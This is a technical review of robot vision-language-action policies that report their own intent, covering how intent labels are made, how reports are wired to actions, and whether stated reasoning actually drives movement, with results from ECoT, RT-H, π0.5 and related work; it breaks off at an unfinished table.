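# Robot policies that report their own intent: methods, labels, and comparison with after-the-fact explanation

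## Robot policies and what it means for one to report its goal

A robot policy is a model that maps a robot's observations and an instruction to actions. The observations are usually camera images and proprioception, the robot's own reading of its joint positions and gripper. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build these by taking a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and training it further to output robot movements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, count RT-2 as a milestone of this approach because its developers added robot actions to a vision-language model's output vocabulary. OpenVLA and the π0 family of models also build on pretrained networks.

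An ordinary vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs only motor commands, so a person watching the robot has to guess what its movements are for. Some developers therefore train the policy to also output its current objective, in the form of a sentence, a planned motion or an estimate of progress. The usefulness of such a report depends on what it contains and where it is produced in the computation that generates the movement.

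### How a VLA learns to move

Developers train VLAs largely by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from recorded demonstrations. Each recording contains the images, the robot's state and the commands at every moment while someone carried out the task. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes collecting demonstrations, choosing a network and a loss function that measures how far the network's predicted actions are from the demonstrated ones, and then adjusting the network's parameters θ to make that loss small. In probabilistic form, the network assigns a probability π_θ(a | o) to action a in situation o, and training minimises the sum of −log π_θ(a | o) over the dataset. The instruction is part of o, but the demonstrator's reason for each movement is not included in the sum.

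A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that an early error may bring the robot to a state the demonstrator rarely visited, where another error is more likely (*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, 2026). These are also the moments when a bystander would most want to know what the robot is trying to do.

Most VLAs predict a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk, in one step. *ReAT* (2026) uses a chunk of H actions, and the robot executes the first few before it takes a new observation and plans again. Developers set the chunk length and the number of executed actions separately, because longer chunks make motion smoother, while executing fewer actions before replanning lets the robot react sooner.

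There are two common ways to generate the chunk. One is to divide each continuous command into bins, treat each bin as a token, and have the network generate the movement one token at a time, as a language model generates text. The other is to use a flow-matching action decoder, often called an action expert, which turns random noise into the whole chunk at once. During training, the decoder receives a mixture X = τA + (1 − τ)ε, where A is the demonstrated chunk, ε is random noise, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. It learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At deployment, it starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions in a few small steps from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Different starting noise can produce different chunks, which is useful when a task allows several good movements.

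### Why the movement does not give the intent away

*LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same displacement of a robot's hand may be a normal approach to an object, a correction after a missed grasp, or an oscillation. An operator would presumably let the approach continue, watch the correction closely and stop the oscillation, yet the motor commands could be identical in all three cases during that movement.

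Lee, Mo and Han (2026) observe in *Act with Intent* that one objective can be reached through many movements, and that similar stages of manipulation serve different objectives in different tasks. For example, closing the gripper on a cup may be the start of pouring or of clearing the table. An observer can use the scene and the instruction to narrow the possibilities, but more than one may remain.

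Engineers can design a robot's motion to reveal more about its goal. Roboticists call this legibility. For Dragan and colleagues, motion is legible if an observer can anticipate the robot's goal from it, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal can foresee the path. A legible reach toward one of two cups may swing wide to make clear which cup the robot is heading for. Methods for producing legible motion need a model of the human observer. The plain behaviour-cloning loss has no term for such a model, so a cloned policy is only as legible as its demonstrations.

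### Four things that go by the name of goal

Papers on this subject use "goal" and "intent" to mean at least four different things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. Suppose a robot receives the instruction "put the bowl on the stove".

The instruction is what the user asked the robot to do. It covers the whole task and normally stays the same throughout.

The policy's local objective is what its next movements are meant to achieve under that instruction, for instance "grasp the bowl". It changes several times during a task. Lee and colleagues define intent as this local objective, and a self-reporting policy is supposed to report it.

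*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot policy can complete a task that its instruction did not ask for. Jang and colleagues ran six trained VLA checkpoints from 200 starting positions in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. They gave the checkpoints an empty instruction, so the correct response was to hold still. All six started moving in every episode, and five of them completed one of the ten tasks in between 30.5% and 94.0% of episodes. With two of the checkpoints, sentences describing impossible actions still led to a completed task in 61.0% to 73.0% of episodes. The training data explain much of this, because every input is paired with a demonstrated action and the policy never sees an example in which it should do nothing. The checkpoints were tuned to one simulated benchmark, and a policy trained on more varied data might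 behave better. Even so, the result rules out inferring the policy's objective from the instruction. But it does not prove that anything inside the network represents the task that the robot completed, and Jang and colleagues say that the policies they studied have no explicit representation of intent.

The demonstrator's purpose is a third matter. The person who recorded the data may have nudged a plate aside to make room or because her hand slipped, and the recording looks the same either way. Lee and colleagues note that robot demonstrations do not explicitly label the local objective, so someone has to reconstruct it afterwards. *R^3* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model an expert's recorded choice of instruction and asks it to explain why the choice makes sense in the current scene. The resulting text gives a plausible purpose, which may not be the demonstrator's own,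 and a policy trained on it learns to produce text of the same kind.

Finally, "intent" can refer to what the human wants the robot to do. *IntentionVLA* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot to handle indirect requests such as "I want to call my friend", where the right response is to fetch the phone. In the paper's illustration, π0 picks up a rag instead. Understanding what a person wants is a different ability from reporting one's own goal. A robot could correctly fetch the phone without reporting what it is doing, or mistakenly reach for the rag and accurately report that it is doing so.

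### Built-in reports and post-hoc explanations

Research on explainable robots is much older than VLAs, and some of the earlier systems were easier to explain. A belief-desire-intention agent, for example, stores its beliefs and goals as symbols and chooses its actions by deliberating over them. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how an algorithm explains an action by searching a log of these stored states for the beliefs and goals behind it. A VLA keeps no such log, and none of the numbers that make up its parameters and activations is labelled with a goal such as "grasp the bowl".

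In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) call explainability intrinsic when a model is explainable by design, and post-hoc when a separate mechanism explains the decision or action afterwards. For VLAs, the corresponding terms are built-in report and post-hoc explanation. A built-in report is a statement or signal of intent that the policy learns during training to output with its actions. A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation from the policy's behaviour or internals, and the policy is not trained to give it.

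Post-hoc methods differ widely in what they examine. Sado and colleagues describe a rationale generator for an agent that plays the video game Frogger. The generator is a network trained on what human players said while thinking aloud, so its output sounds like a person's reasons regardless of what the agent computed. Other methods examine the network's internals. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) examined internal vectors of OpenVLA and π0 and found that many still correspond to meaningful groups of words, although the models output actions. Sado and colleagues note that a post-hoc explanation need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. This makes post-hoc methods easy to apply to any system, but it is also the standard criticism of them.

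A VLA with a built-in report is the same opaque network with one more output, which it can get wrong just as it can get a movement wrong. The report does not make the VLA intrinsically explainable in the way that a linear model is. Linear models are the classic example in machine learning because a person can inspect them term by term.

Some cases are borderline. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) paired a driving controller with a second network that writes sentences such as "The car is driving forward because there are no other cars in its lane". The paper calls these explanations introspective because the second network uses the controller's attention map, which marks the image regions that the controller relies on. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists three variants: the second network uses the controller's own map, is trained to produce a map similar to the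 controller's, or has no such constraint. The second network is a separate module in all three, but each variant ties it less closely to the controller than the one before.

### Three ways to wire a report to an action

Here, o is everything the policy receives, including the instruction, z is the report, and a is the action chunk. Developers can connect the three in different orders. By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution over z and a can be written in either of the first two forms below, so the formulas are meant to show which part of the network receives which inputs.

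**A policy can generate its intent first, then its action.** It produces the report z from the observation o, then computes the movement a from both, which gives p(z | o) · p(a | z, o). In embodied chain of thought, for example, a VLA writes text about the scene and its plan before it acts. The report need not be text. The policy in *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) first writes a coarse plan in action tokens, then the tokens that the robot executes.

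This report includes studies of driving models that test the same question, since many of these models share this structure. One is Alpamayo, a driving VLA from NVIDIA. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it writes a "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes, and a flow-matching expert then uses the internal states for that text to generate acceleration and steering curvature. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-step factorisation for the driving models it examines. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) applies one method to both a version of Alpamayo and DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms.

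With this wiring, the report can influence the action but doesn't have to. The action decoder also receives o, and if the images already determine a good movement, training may leave p(a | z, o) almost equal to p(a | o), in which case z makes little difference. The decoder may also receive something other than the visible report. The network LM-X predicts progress, then the motion to the next event, then the action, but its action module receives the event module's hidden state, not the planned motion that an operator would see. Manalu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the driving model ORION, whose planner uses an internal planning vector instead of the emitted text. Editing only the visible report in such a system would not change the movement.

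**Action first, then intent.** The policy chooses an action and then generates a report conditioned on it, p(a | o) · p(z | a, o). The report cannot influence that action, but it can influence later ones if the policy keeps the report as part of its input. Because the report is conditioned on the action, the policy can avoid reporting a left turn when the car is about to go right, but the reason it gives for the turn may still be made up. The 2018 driving system is close to this design, except that its text-generating network works from the controller's attention.

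In a policy with **separate heads on shared features**, one network turns the observation o into internal features h = f(o). One output head produces the report z from h, and another produces the action a, so their joint distribution is p(z | h) · p(a | h). Neither head receives the other's output, so the report does not influence the action at run time. The two usually agree because they are computed from the same features, but they can disagree when the scene leaves a real choice. For example, if an obstacle can be passed equally well on either side and each head picks a side at random, the report will name the wrong side half the time.

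A report can also affect behaviour through training. If learning to write the report changes the shared features, it changes the actions computed from them, even if the policy's action decoder never reads the report. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) makes a controlled comparison of three policies to study this effect. The first two are trained on the same sequences of observation, text and action. In the first, the action expert attends to both the context c and the reasoning text r, giving π(a | c, r). In the second, a mask hides the text from the action expert, giving π(a | c). The third is trained without any reasoning text. The difference between the third and second policies measures what the text contributes through training, and the difference between the second and first measures what reading it adds. Lu and colleagues also note that the policy writes r from c alone, so reading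 the text gives the action expert extra computation but no new information about the scene.

The masked policy also shows that the order in which a policy produces text and action doesn't always show whether one depends on the other. On tasks that require memory, such as counting button presses, it computes the action first and writes its text while the robot is already moving. The text is generated from the context, not the action, so for the current movement the two act as separate heads. But the text is then added to a running list of past subtasks, which is included in the input to every later call, so it can influence what the robot does next.

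A policy built to produce its intent before its action may in practice work like one with separate heads. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) concludes from its tests that current driving VLAs produce language reasoning in parallel with the trajectory "rather than upstream of" it. Manalu and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Song and colleagues that such reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator", but object that the evidence came from comparing differently trained models. That study did not test whether changing the meaning of one fixed model's written reasoning changed how the car drove.

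## What an intent label looks like and who writes it

However developers connect a report to an action, the policy learns to report from intent labels, which a person or a program adds to the recordings afterwards. These labels take several forms, and a policy can only learn to report in the form its labels use.

### One demonstration, seven labels

This example and its numbers are invented. In a 12-second recording, a person steers a robot arm by remote control to carry out the instruction "put the bowl in the drawer". The drawer is already open. The gripper moves down toward the bowl, bumps it slightly to the side at second 3, closes on the rim at 3.5 and has a firm hold at 4. It carries the bowl to above the drawer by second 8, lowers it, lets go at second 10 and withdraws.

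The table gives seven possible labels for a single moment, two seconds into the recording.

| Form of label | Label at second 2 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask sentence | "Pick up the bowl" | An annotator or a vision-language model |
| Fine motion phrase | "Move down and left" | A program that reads the robot's recorded positions |
| Full reasoning trace | "Plan: pick up the bowl, carry it to the drawer, put it in, let go. The gripper is empty and the bowl is below it to the left, so the robot should pick up the bowl. Move down and left." | A language model working from other labels |
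| Goal image | The camera frame from second 4, with the bowl in the gripper | A later frame of the same recording |
| Motion to the next event | 6 cm down and 3 cm left, to the point where the gripper closes | Recorded positions, once someone has marked the event |
| Progress number | 0.17 (2 of 12 seconds) | Timestamps of the finished recording |
| Teacher's hidden vector | (0.21, −1.07, 0.44, …), several hundred numbers long | The internal state of another network, called the teacher |

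"Move down and left" would fit equally well if the robot were reaching for a spoon beside the bowl. "Pick up the bowl" specifies the goal but not the path. The hidden vector may contain more information than either label, but people can't read it, so a policy trained on it learns a latent intent without reporting it. The progress number depends on whether it is measured over the whole task or the current subtask. At second 2, progress is 0.17 for the whole task but 0.5 for the subtask "pick up the bowl", which ends at second 4.

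Computing the goal image, the motion to the next event (which LM-X also uses) and the progress number requires the part of the recording after second 2. Whoever computes them already knows how the episode went, whereas the policy will have to predict them.

The same subtask sentence can be used in training as a command that the policy takes as input or as a report that it outputs. Some of the largest label collections began as sets of commands, which only have to fit the movements that follow them.

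### Captions written by people

In *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) built Language-Table, a dataset of a robot arm pushing coloured blocks around a board. Operators drove four robots in sessions of about ten minutes. They received prompts such as "make a square shape out of the blocks", which they could ignore, and the researchers discarded each prompt after the session. Then 64 crowdworkers watched the videos. In each video they looked for 24 coherent behaviours, marked where each one started and ended, and described it as a command.

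This produced 299,000 labelled stretches of movement, averaging 5.8 seconds, with 87,000 different wordings. Captioning was slower than driving the robots, even with 16 times as many annotators as robots. When training began, only 18% of the recorded time had labels.

Earlier projects had cut the videos into random windows. Lynch and colleagues compared this method with letting annotators choose the boundaries. Of the captions for random windows, 47% directed the robot to an object or location, and 16% contained several commands. When annotators chose the boundaries, the figures were 83% and under 1%, almost the same as for the commands people gave the robot at test time. In the bowl recording, an annotator given a random window from second 3 to second 9 would have to describe a grasp, a transfer and half of a placement in one sentence.

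A caption in Language-Table is one person's description of what another person's movement accomplished. The prompts, which were discarded, were the only record of what the operators might have had in mind.

### The ECoT pipeline

Models can caption far more cheaply than people. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced embodied chain of thought (ECoT) for VLAs, and they needed a reasoning text for every step of a large robot dataset. Their automatic pipeline would treat the bowl recording as follows:

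1. A vision-language model describes the scene, for example "a white bowl on a table beside an open drawer".
2. An object detector draws a box around each object and records its image coordinates.
3. A program turns changes in the robot's recorded state into phrases from a template, such as "move down and left" at second 2 and "close gripper" at 3.5.
4. The pipeline locates the gripper in the image.
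5. Gemini, a language model from Google, receives features from the earlier steps as text and writes the plan, the current subtask and the reasons for each step.

The policy then trains on this text followed by the recorded action.

Only the final step produces anything resembling intent. In this step, Zawalski and colleagues tell Gemini that the robot completed the task and ask it to justify each executed step. Gemini therefore starts from the movements and generates reasons to fit them. For the accidental bump at second 3, it might write that the robot is aligning itself with the bowl. Because it works from text and not from the video, it is unlikely to detect the accident.

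A policy can also copy mistakes in its labels. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues) shows the output of policies trained on such labels while a real arm puts a red pepper in a yellow basket. The policies list "the robot task" among the visible objects and give it a bounding box. Presumably the phrase got into the detector's input during labelling, and the policies learned to list it as an object.

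### Larger suites and more detailed language

In *RoboInter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software drafts the labels and people correct them. The dataset covers more than 230,000 episodes in 571 scenes, mostly from two public collections. It has over ten kinds of label, including subtask sentences, object boxes, contact points and the gripper's path across the image.

ChatGPT drafts a plan from the task description and the opening image. Annotators then watch the video and correct the draft to match what happened. They cut the video into clips, assign each clip one of 15 skills, and fill in that skill's template, such as "pick up [object] [position]". They also mark the frame in which the gripper first touches the object. A segmentation model then outlines the object in every frame, and annotators discard any object whose outline fails three checks in a row. Afterwards, they review one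 another's work.

Fixed rules determine where a clip begins and ends. A "pick" starts when the gripper approaches the object and ends when it holds the object securely. A "place" lasts until the gripper has let go and withdrawn. Annotators merge small repositioning movements into the neighbouring clip. Under these rules, the bowl recording would become "pick up the bowl" until second 4, "transfer the bowl from the table to the drawer" until second 8, and "place the bowl in the drawer" until the end. The bump would be included in the pick, with no label of its own. These rules make labels consistent, but they also hide the moments when the demonstrator's purpose is least clear.

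Li and colleagues tested on a real arm whether a policy gains from producing such labels while it works. They compared a policy that learned to generate the labels along with its actions to one that only inherited a network trained on them. Under familiar conditions, the policy that generated labels succeeded in 68.3% of trials, against 77.3% for the other. With new objects, positions or backgrounds, the rates were 60.0% and 58.3%, a difference of one trial, given 15 trials on each of four tasks. An ordinary policy with neither feature succeeded in 65.0% of trials under familiar conditions and 38.3% under new ones, so most of the gain in new conditions came from training on the labels.

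Another approach is to describe the same behaviour in many ways. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started from 38,000 task labels in Bridge, a collection of demonstrations with a small robot arm. They ran vision models over the recordings to track the objects and the gripper. Gemini split the episodes into 206,000 subtasks and then restated them in several styles, producing nearly two million commands. For the bowl, these might include "reach for the bowl", "move down and left", "grasp at [x, y]" and a list of pixels for the gripper to follow.

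In a separate query, Gemini received the first frame of each subtask and explained why the robot needed to do it. Chen and colleagues call these explanations "post-hoc rationales", which is accurate because each subtask existed before Gemini explained it.

### How detailed a label should be, and in which words

A useful report of intent has to be more specific than the overall task but less specific than the immediate motion. "Put the bowl in the drawer" is true for all 12 seconds of the task, so an observer learns nothing from it about the current movement. "Move down and left" describes that movement, but the observer can already see it. In the data, different levels of detail between these two work better for different purposes.

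Li and colleagues measured how much different labels help a model predict recorded movements. They gave the model the correct annotations as input and scored its predictions, with higher scores for closer matches. Subtask sentences, the labels closest to a statement of purpose, barely raised the score, from 0.309 without labels to 0.315. Adding skills, object boxes, gripper boxes and contact areas raised it to 0.344, and also adding the gripper's future path raised it to 0.386. The last gain is unsurprising, since the future path is very nearly the movement itself.

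No single level of detail works best for steering a robot, either. Chen and colleagues had a person watch their policy and issue new commands at least two seconds apart. The person completed nearly all tasks when every style of command was available. When the person was limited to one style at a time, pixel positions and paths worked best for handling objects missing from the robot's training data, and motion phrases worked best for tasks that depended on spatial relations.

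Annotators may also agree on a label but disagree about when it applies. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled robot recordings independently. The paper cautions that agreement on an event's main category does not establish agreement on its boundaries. If one annotator starts "grasp the bowl" when the gripper begins to descend and another waits until it touches the rim, they assign different intents to the seconds in between, when an operator could still stop the robot from grasping the wrong thing.

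Differences in wording also make text loss harder to interpret. Suppose half the annotators write "pick up the bowl" and the other half write "grasp the bowl". A policy can do no better than give each sentence a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, on every example, even if it always identifies the objective correctly. A low text loss can therefore reflect uniform phrasing, and a higher one doesn't necessarily mean that the policy misunderstands the task. Templates reduce this noise but are less flexible. Comparing reports with labels word for word has the same problem, because it counts correct paraphrases as errors.

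### Keeping the reasoning that predicts the action

Much of what an automatic pipeline writes is irrelevant to the next movement. A full trace for the bowl, for example, might list every plate on the table. Ganai and colleagues developed R&B-EnCoRe, a method in which a model selects its own training labels. For robot arms, they began with seven kinds of text: the plan, the visible objects, the subtask, an explanation of the subtask, the move, an explanation of the move, and the gripper position.

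They first make several versions of each trace by randomly dropping each kind of text, with probability 0.2 for robot arms and 0.5 for navigation and driving. They then train one model on two tasks. In the first, the model takes the observation o, writes a trace z, and then predicts the action a, which gives p(z, a | o). In the second, it takes both the observation and the recorded action and writes a trace that explains the action, which gives q(z | o, a).

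For every recorded action, the model now proposes K traces from q. Each trace receives the weight

w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a).

By the chain rule, the numerator equals p(z | o) · p(a | z, o). A trace scores well if the policy could plausibly have generated it without access to the recorded action, and if the trace makes that action likely. Dividing by q corrects for traces that the model generates too often. The method samples one trace with probability proportional to its weight, then trains a new policy on the chosen traces.

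Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short trace about the bowl's position has p(z | o) = 0.2, p(a | z, o) = 0.5 and q = 0.25, so its weight is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.4. A trace that lists every plate has p(z | o) = 0.2, p(a | z, o) = 0.2 and q = 0.2, so its weight is 0.2. The method would choose the short trace two times out of three.

Ganai and colleagues prove that, on average, these weights measure how much closer a kind of text brings the model's predicted actions to the expert's. In a simulated benchmark of 90 manipulation tasks, the policy succeeded 79.5% of the time with the selected traces, 78.6% with complete traces, and 75.9% with no reasoning. The gain over complete traces is small, but the policy generated half as many tokens. On a driving dataset, the average collision rate fell from 0.38% with complete reasoning to 0.30% with selected reasoning.

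The improvement was larger on a real robot arm. Across the nine tasks, the policy trained on selected traces succeeded in 94 of 117 trials, compared with 74 for complete traces and 62 for no reasoning. The researchers suppressed text output during these trials to save time, so the selected labels improved the policy through training, but nobody watching the robot would have received a report.

The selection is also fairly loose. To test it, Ganai and colleagues added subjective descriptions of the weather to the reasoning for legged robots. The method removed these more often than any other kind of text, yet they remained in about 37% of the selected traces. In the simulated manipulation tasks, the method favoured short move phrases over the sentences explaining them, because the explanations rarely helped to predict the action. That makes sense for control, but an operator would lose the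 sentences written to explain why the robot is moving.

### Why a correct label may still be the wrong report

Better annotation leaves a more basic difficulty in place. The argument has four premises:

1. A demonstration records what the demonstrator observed and did, but not why.
2. Whoever writes the label infers a purpose from the finished recording, often knowing that the task succeeded.
3. Training rewards the policy for producing the label that an annotator would attach to similar observations.
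4. The loss on the label never compares it with the computation that produces the policy's own movement.

A policy can therefore score well on its intent labels by learning what an annotator would say about such behaviour, which may differ from what drives the policy's own behaviour.

The premise about missing purposes is the easiest one to attack, because a demonstrator could narrate her intentions while she steers the robot. Her account would settle whether the bump against the bowl was deliberate. The label would then describe her purpose accurately, but it would not necessarily explain the policy's actions. The policy may close its gripper because a pale, round shape has reached a certain place in the image, and report "pick up the bowl" because she said that at the same point in her demonstration. The argument depends mainly on what the training loss rewards, which honest labels do not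 change.

The best reply is that developers can make the movement depend on the label. Chen and colleagues do this by splitting the work between two models. A high-level model sees the whole task, writes its reasoning and issues a command. The low-level policy receives the command and the camera image but not the original task. If two commands call for different movements in the same scene, the policy has to use the command to choose correctly. A person successfully steered the policy by changing its commands, which is good evidence that it uses them.

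This reply works for the command, but a full report of intent includes more than the command. The low-level policy also sees the image and has its own learned tendencies. Chen and colleagues found that when told to "move left", it heads left toward an object instead of moving left unconditionally. The explanation behind the command never reaches the low-level policy, so whether the explanation affects anything depends on the high-level model. A single network that writes its own text can also learn to ignore that text, and Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can deviate from its stated plan. Developers can encourage a policy to depend on its label through design, but they have to check whether each trained policy does.

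### Failed attempts

Demonstrations contain few failures, so labels are scarce for the moments when a report would matter most. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) presents 3,718 labelled episodes from real robots. All 600 human demonstrations count as successes, while 2,288 of the 3,118 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the robot count as failures. A policy that learned its reports only from demonstrations like these would spend most of its working time in situations for which it had seen no labels. The ECoT prompt assumes success, so it would be wrong for nearly three quarters of the policy episodes.

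Researchers can also label failures in hindsight, but the usual method treats the failure as if it were intended. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) describes a method that replaces the original instruction with one that fits the unintended behaviour. If the robot drops the bowl beside the drawer, the new label might read "put the bowl on the floor". This is sensible for teaching a robot to follow commands, because the episode becomes a successful example of a different command. But the label is false as a report of intent, because the robot was carrying the bowl to the drawer. Labels in Language-Table could be false in the same way, because Lynch and colleagues kept recordings in which operators knocked blocks off the table, and their annotators described behaviours as commands.

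A label for a failed episode would need to record the robot's goal separately from the outcome. *Rollout then Recycle* records the outcome by marking each episode as successful, suboptimal or failed. A single mark for a whole episode does not show when the attempt went wrong or what the robot was trying to do at that moment.

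## Policies that state their intent in words

Text is the easiest kind of report for a bystander to use. A policy that reports in text needs a network that can output both sentences and motor commands. Developers have trained such networks to generate anything from "move arm forward" to several hundred words of reasoning. Policies that generate text often perform tasks better, but generating it takes time. Some recent policies therefore do so only occasionally, and others learn from text in training but generate none while the robot works.

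### How one network produces text and movement

When developers convert movements into tokens, one network can write a sentence and then output a motor command. The conversion loses some precision.

Suppose a sideways displacement ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, and developers divide this range into 50 bins, each 0.002 wide. A displacement of 0.0125 falls into bin 31, counting from 0, so the network learns to output the token for bin 31. At deployment, a program converts that token into the bin's midpoint, 0.013. With only ten bins, the same displacement would become 0.015. OpenVLA uses 256 bins for each of the seven numbers in a command, so one command takes seven tokens.

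Training then treats words and movements alike, with a loss of −log p for each correct token. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) point out that this loss doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large error. If the correct bins are 20 and 25, for example, it treats 21 and 24 no differently from 5 and 45.

The alternative is a separate action decoder that reads the text's hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, use both methods in turn. They first train the whole model on tokens, because this is fast. They then add a flow-matching action expert, because generating movements token by token is too slow for real-time control. In this second stage the loss is

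L = L_text + α · L_flow,

where L_text is the loss on the tokens, L_flow is the squared error in the action expert's predicted direction from noise to movement, and α is 10. At deployment, the model writes its text first, and the action expert then produces a chunk in ten steps while attending to that text.

### Words for the arm's next motion

Early reports of this kind described only the next motion. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with 55 billion parameters to write a phrase called a language motion, such as "move arm forward" or "close gripper", before each action. A program derived more than 2,500 different language motions from the robot's recorded movements, without human annotation.

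RT-H answers two queries at every step. The first takes the camera image o and the task g and returns a phrase z. The second takes the image, the task and the phrase, and returns the action a:

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | o, g, z).

Belkhale and colleagues trained RT-H on 100,000 demonstrations and tested it on eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, with ten trials each. RT-H succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 25% for RT-2, which predicts actions directly. When the researchers replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, performance dropped sharply. The words themselves therefore helped, presumably because a pretrained network already represents "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and close gripper" as similar.

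The phrases were also often wrong. On recordings of the more varied tasks, the squared error of the predicted actions was 27.7 for RT-2 and 23.6 for RT-H. RT-H's error fell to 17.8 when the researchers replaced its phrases with the labelled ones.

A language motion is an incomplete report of intent. "Move arm forward" describes a movement the bystander will see a moment later anyway, and it omits the targets and obstacles that the policy also responds to. In one trial, the policy turned this phrase into a movement toward a napkin dispenser, with a slight tilt for the grasp. In another, it turned the same phrase into a movement at a downward angle, with a rotation that kept the gripper clear of a cereal dispenser.

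### Plans, subtasks and object positions

Before each action, the ECoT policy in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask and gives a direction of motion. It then outputs the gripper's position in the image and a bounding box for each object. Zawalski and colleagues built the policy on OpenVLA, the strongest open vision-language-action model at the time, and trained it on text from their automatic labelling pipeline.

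They tested it on a real robot arm in 314 trials per policy, many with unfamiliar objects or instructions. Half of the comparison used a camera view from training, and half used a new one.

| Policy | Familiar view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no text | 44% | 30% |
| Text about subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| Full ECoT text | 66% | 64% |

With the full text, the policy improved on OpenVLA by 22 and 34 percentage points, matching the paper's reported average gain of 28 points. It also outperformed RT-2-X, a closed model with about seven times as many parameters, which reached 47% and 48%.

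The middle row matters most for reports of intent. In the familiar view, text about subtasks raised success by only 4 points, no more than the statistical error on each figure. The motions, gripper positions and object boxes added another 18. In the new view, the two contributions were about equal. So the current subtask, which a person would most want to read, isn't always the part that helps the robot most. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that subtask sentences barely improved their predictions of recorded movements.

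The object boxes can also help a person diagnose a failure. In one failed trial, the robot was told to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. Its text had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver, which pointed to a recognition error rather than a badly aimed grasp. Zawalski and colleagues say that the text and the executed actions often correlate strongly, though this correlation could also arise if both came from the same misreading of the image.

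### Subtasks in the laboratories' models

π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, writes far less than ECoT. Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", it writes one subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates a chunk of movement. In Black and colleagues' notation, ℓ is the instruction and ℓ̂ is the subtask that the model writes:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

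The instruction ℓ does not appear in the first factor on the right, so it can affect the movement only through the subtask sentence, as in Chen and colleagues' two-model system. In RT-H and ECoT, the action can also depend directly on the original task. The text is therefore harder to ignore in π0.5, although the camera images alone may still be enough to choose the action, as they were for the policies that Jang and colleagues tested with an empty instruction.

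The sentence can also contain information that the action expert would otherwise lack. π0.5 uses all four of its robots' cameras to choose the subtask but leaves out the rear camera when it generates movements. If the next plate is behind the robot, the action expert can get that information only from the text. In the arrangement that Lu and colleagues describe, by contrast, the text adds computation but no new information about the scene.

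People annotated most of π0.5's subtasks from recordings, but for the second training stage, expert users also steered a working robot by giving it one subtask command at a time. Each command caused the movement it labels, so nobody had to guess afterwards what the movement was for.

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data. Given only a general instruction, such as "place the dishes in the sink", it chose its own subtasks for jobs that took about two to five minutes. It completed a range of tasks in every home. In mock homes, it clearly outperformed a version trained only on actions. But that version was also trained without images and text from the web, so the comparison doesn't show how much the subtasks contributed.

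*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind model with the same two stages, which turns an instruction into simpler language commands and then turns those into actions. The robot made considerably more progress on long tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, when the model's optional written "thinking" was switched on. The developers say that people can use this text to inspect planned actions and predict the robot's next steps, but they offer only qualitative evidence. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo also writes its reasons before it acts.

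### A policy trained for transparency

In most of this work, developers wanted a more capable robot, and the readable text was a side benefit. Wulff and colleagues instead set out to train a policy that generates text to inform people of what the robot is about to do, and they measured the quality of both the text and the actions.

They started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it on Language-Table, the block-pushing dataset described earlier. Their version of the dataset contains 23,019 episodes, each with a long-term goal, and 399,846 captions for shorter stretches of movement. The model receives a camera image, the long-term goal and a question. When asked "Immediate next step and action?", the model learns to output the current caption and two action tokens, one for each direction across the board. When asked "Next action?", it outputs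 only the action tokens. They first trained some versions of the model on 94,997 planning questions from RoboVQA, a dataset of questions about robot videos.

To score the text, the researchers used ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the recorded caption, and BLEU, which also looks at longer word sequences. To score the actions, they used mean squared error and cosine similarity. For a demonstrated displacement a and a predicted displacement â, the cosine similarity is

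cos(a, â) = (a · â) / (‖a‖ ‖â‖).

It equals 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. A model that output random directions would average about 0.

| Output | Bins | ROUGE-1 | Cosine similarity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
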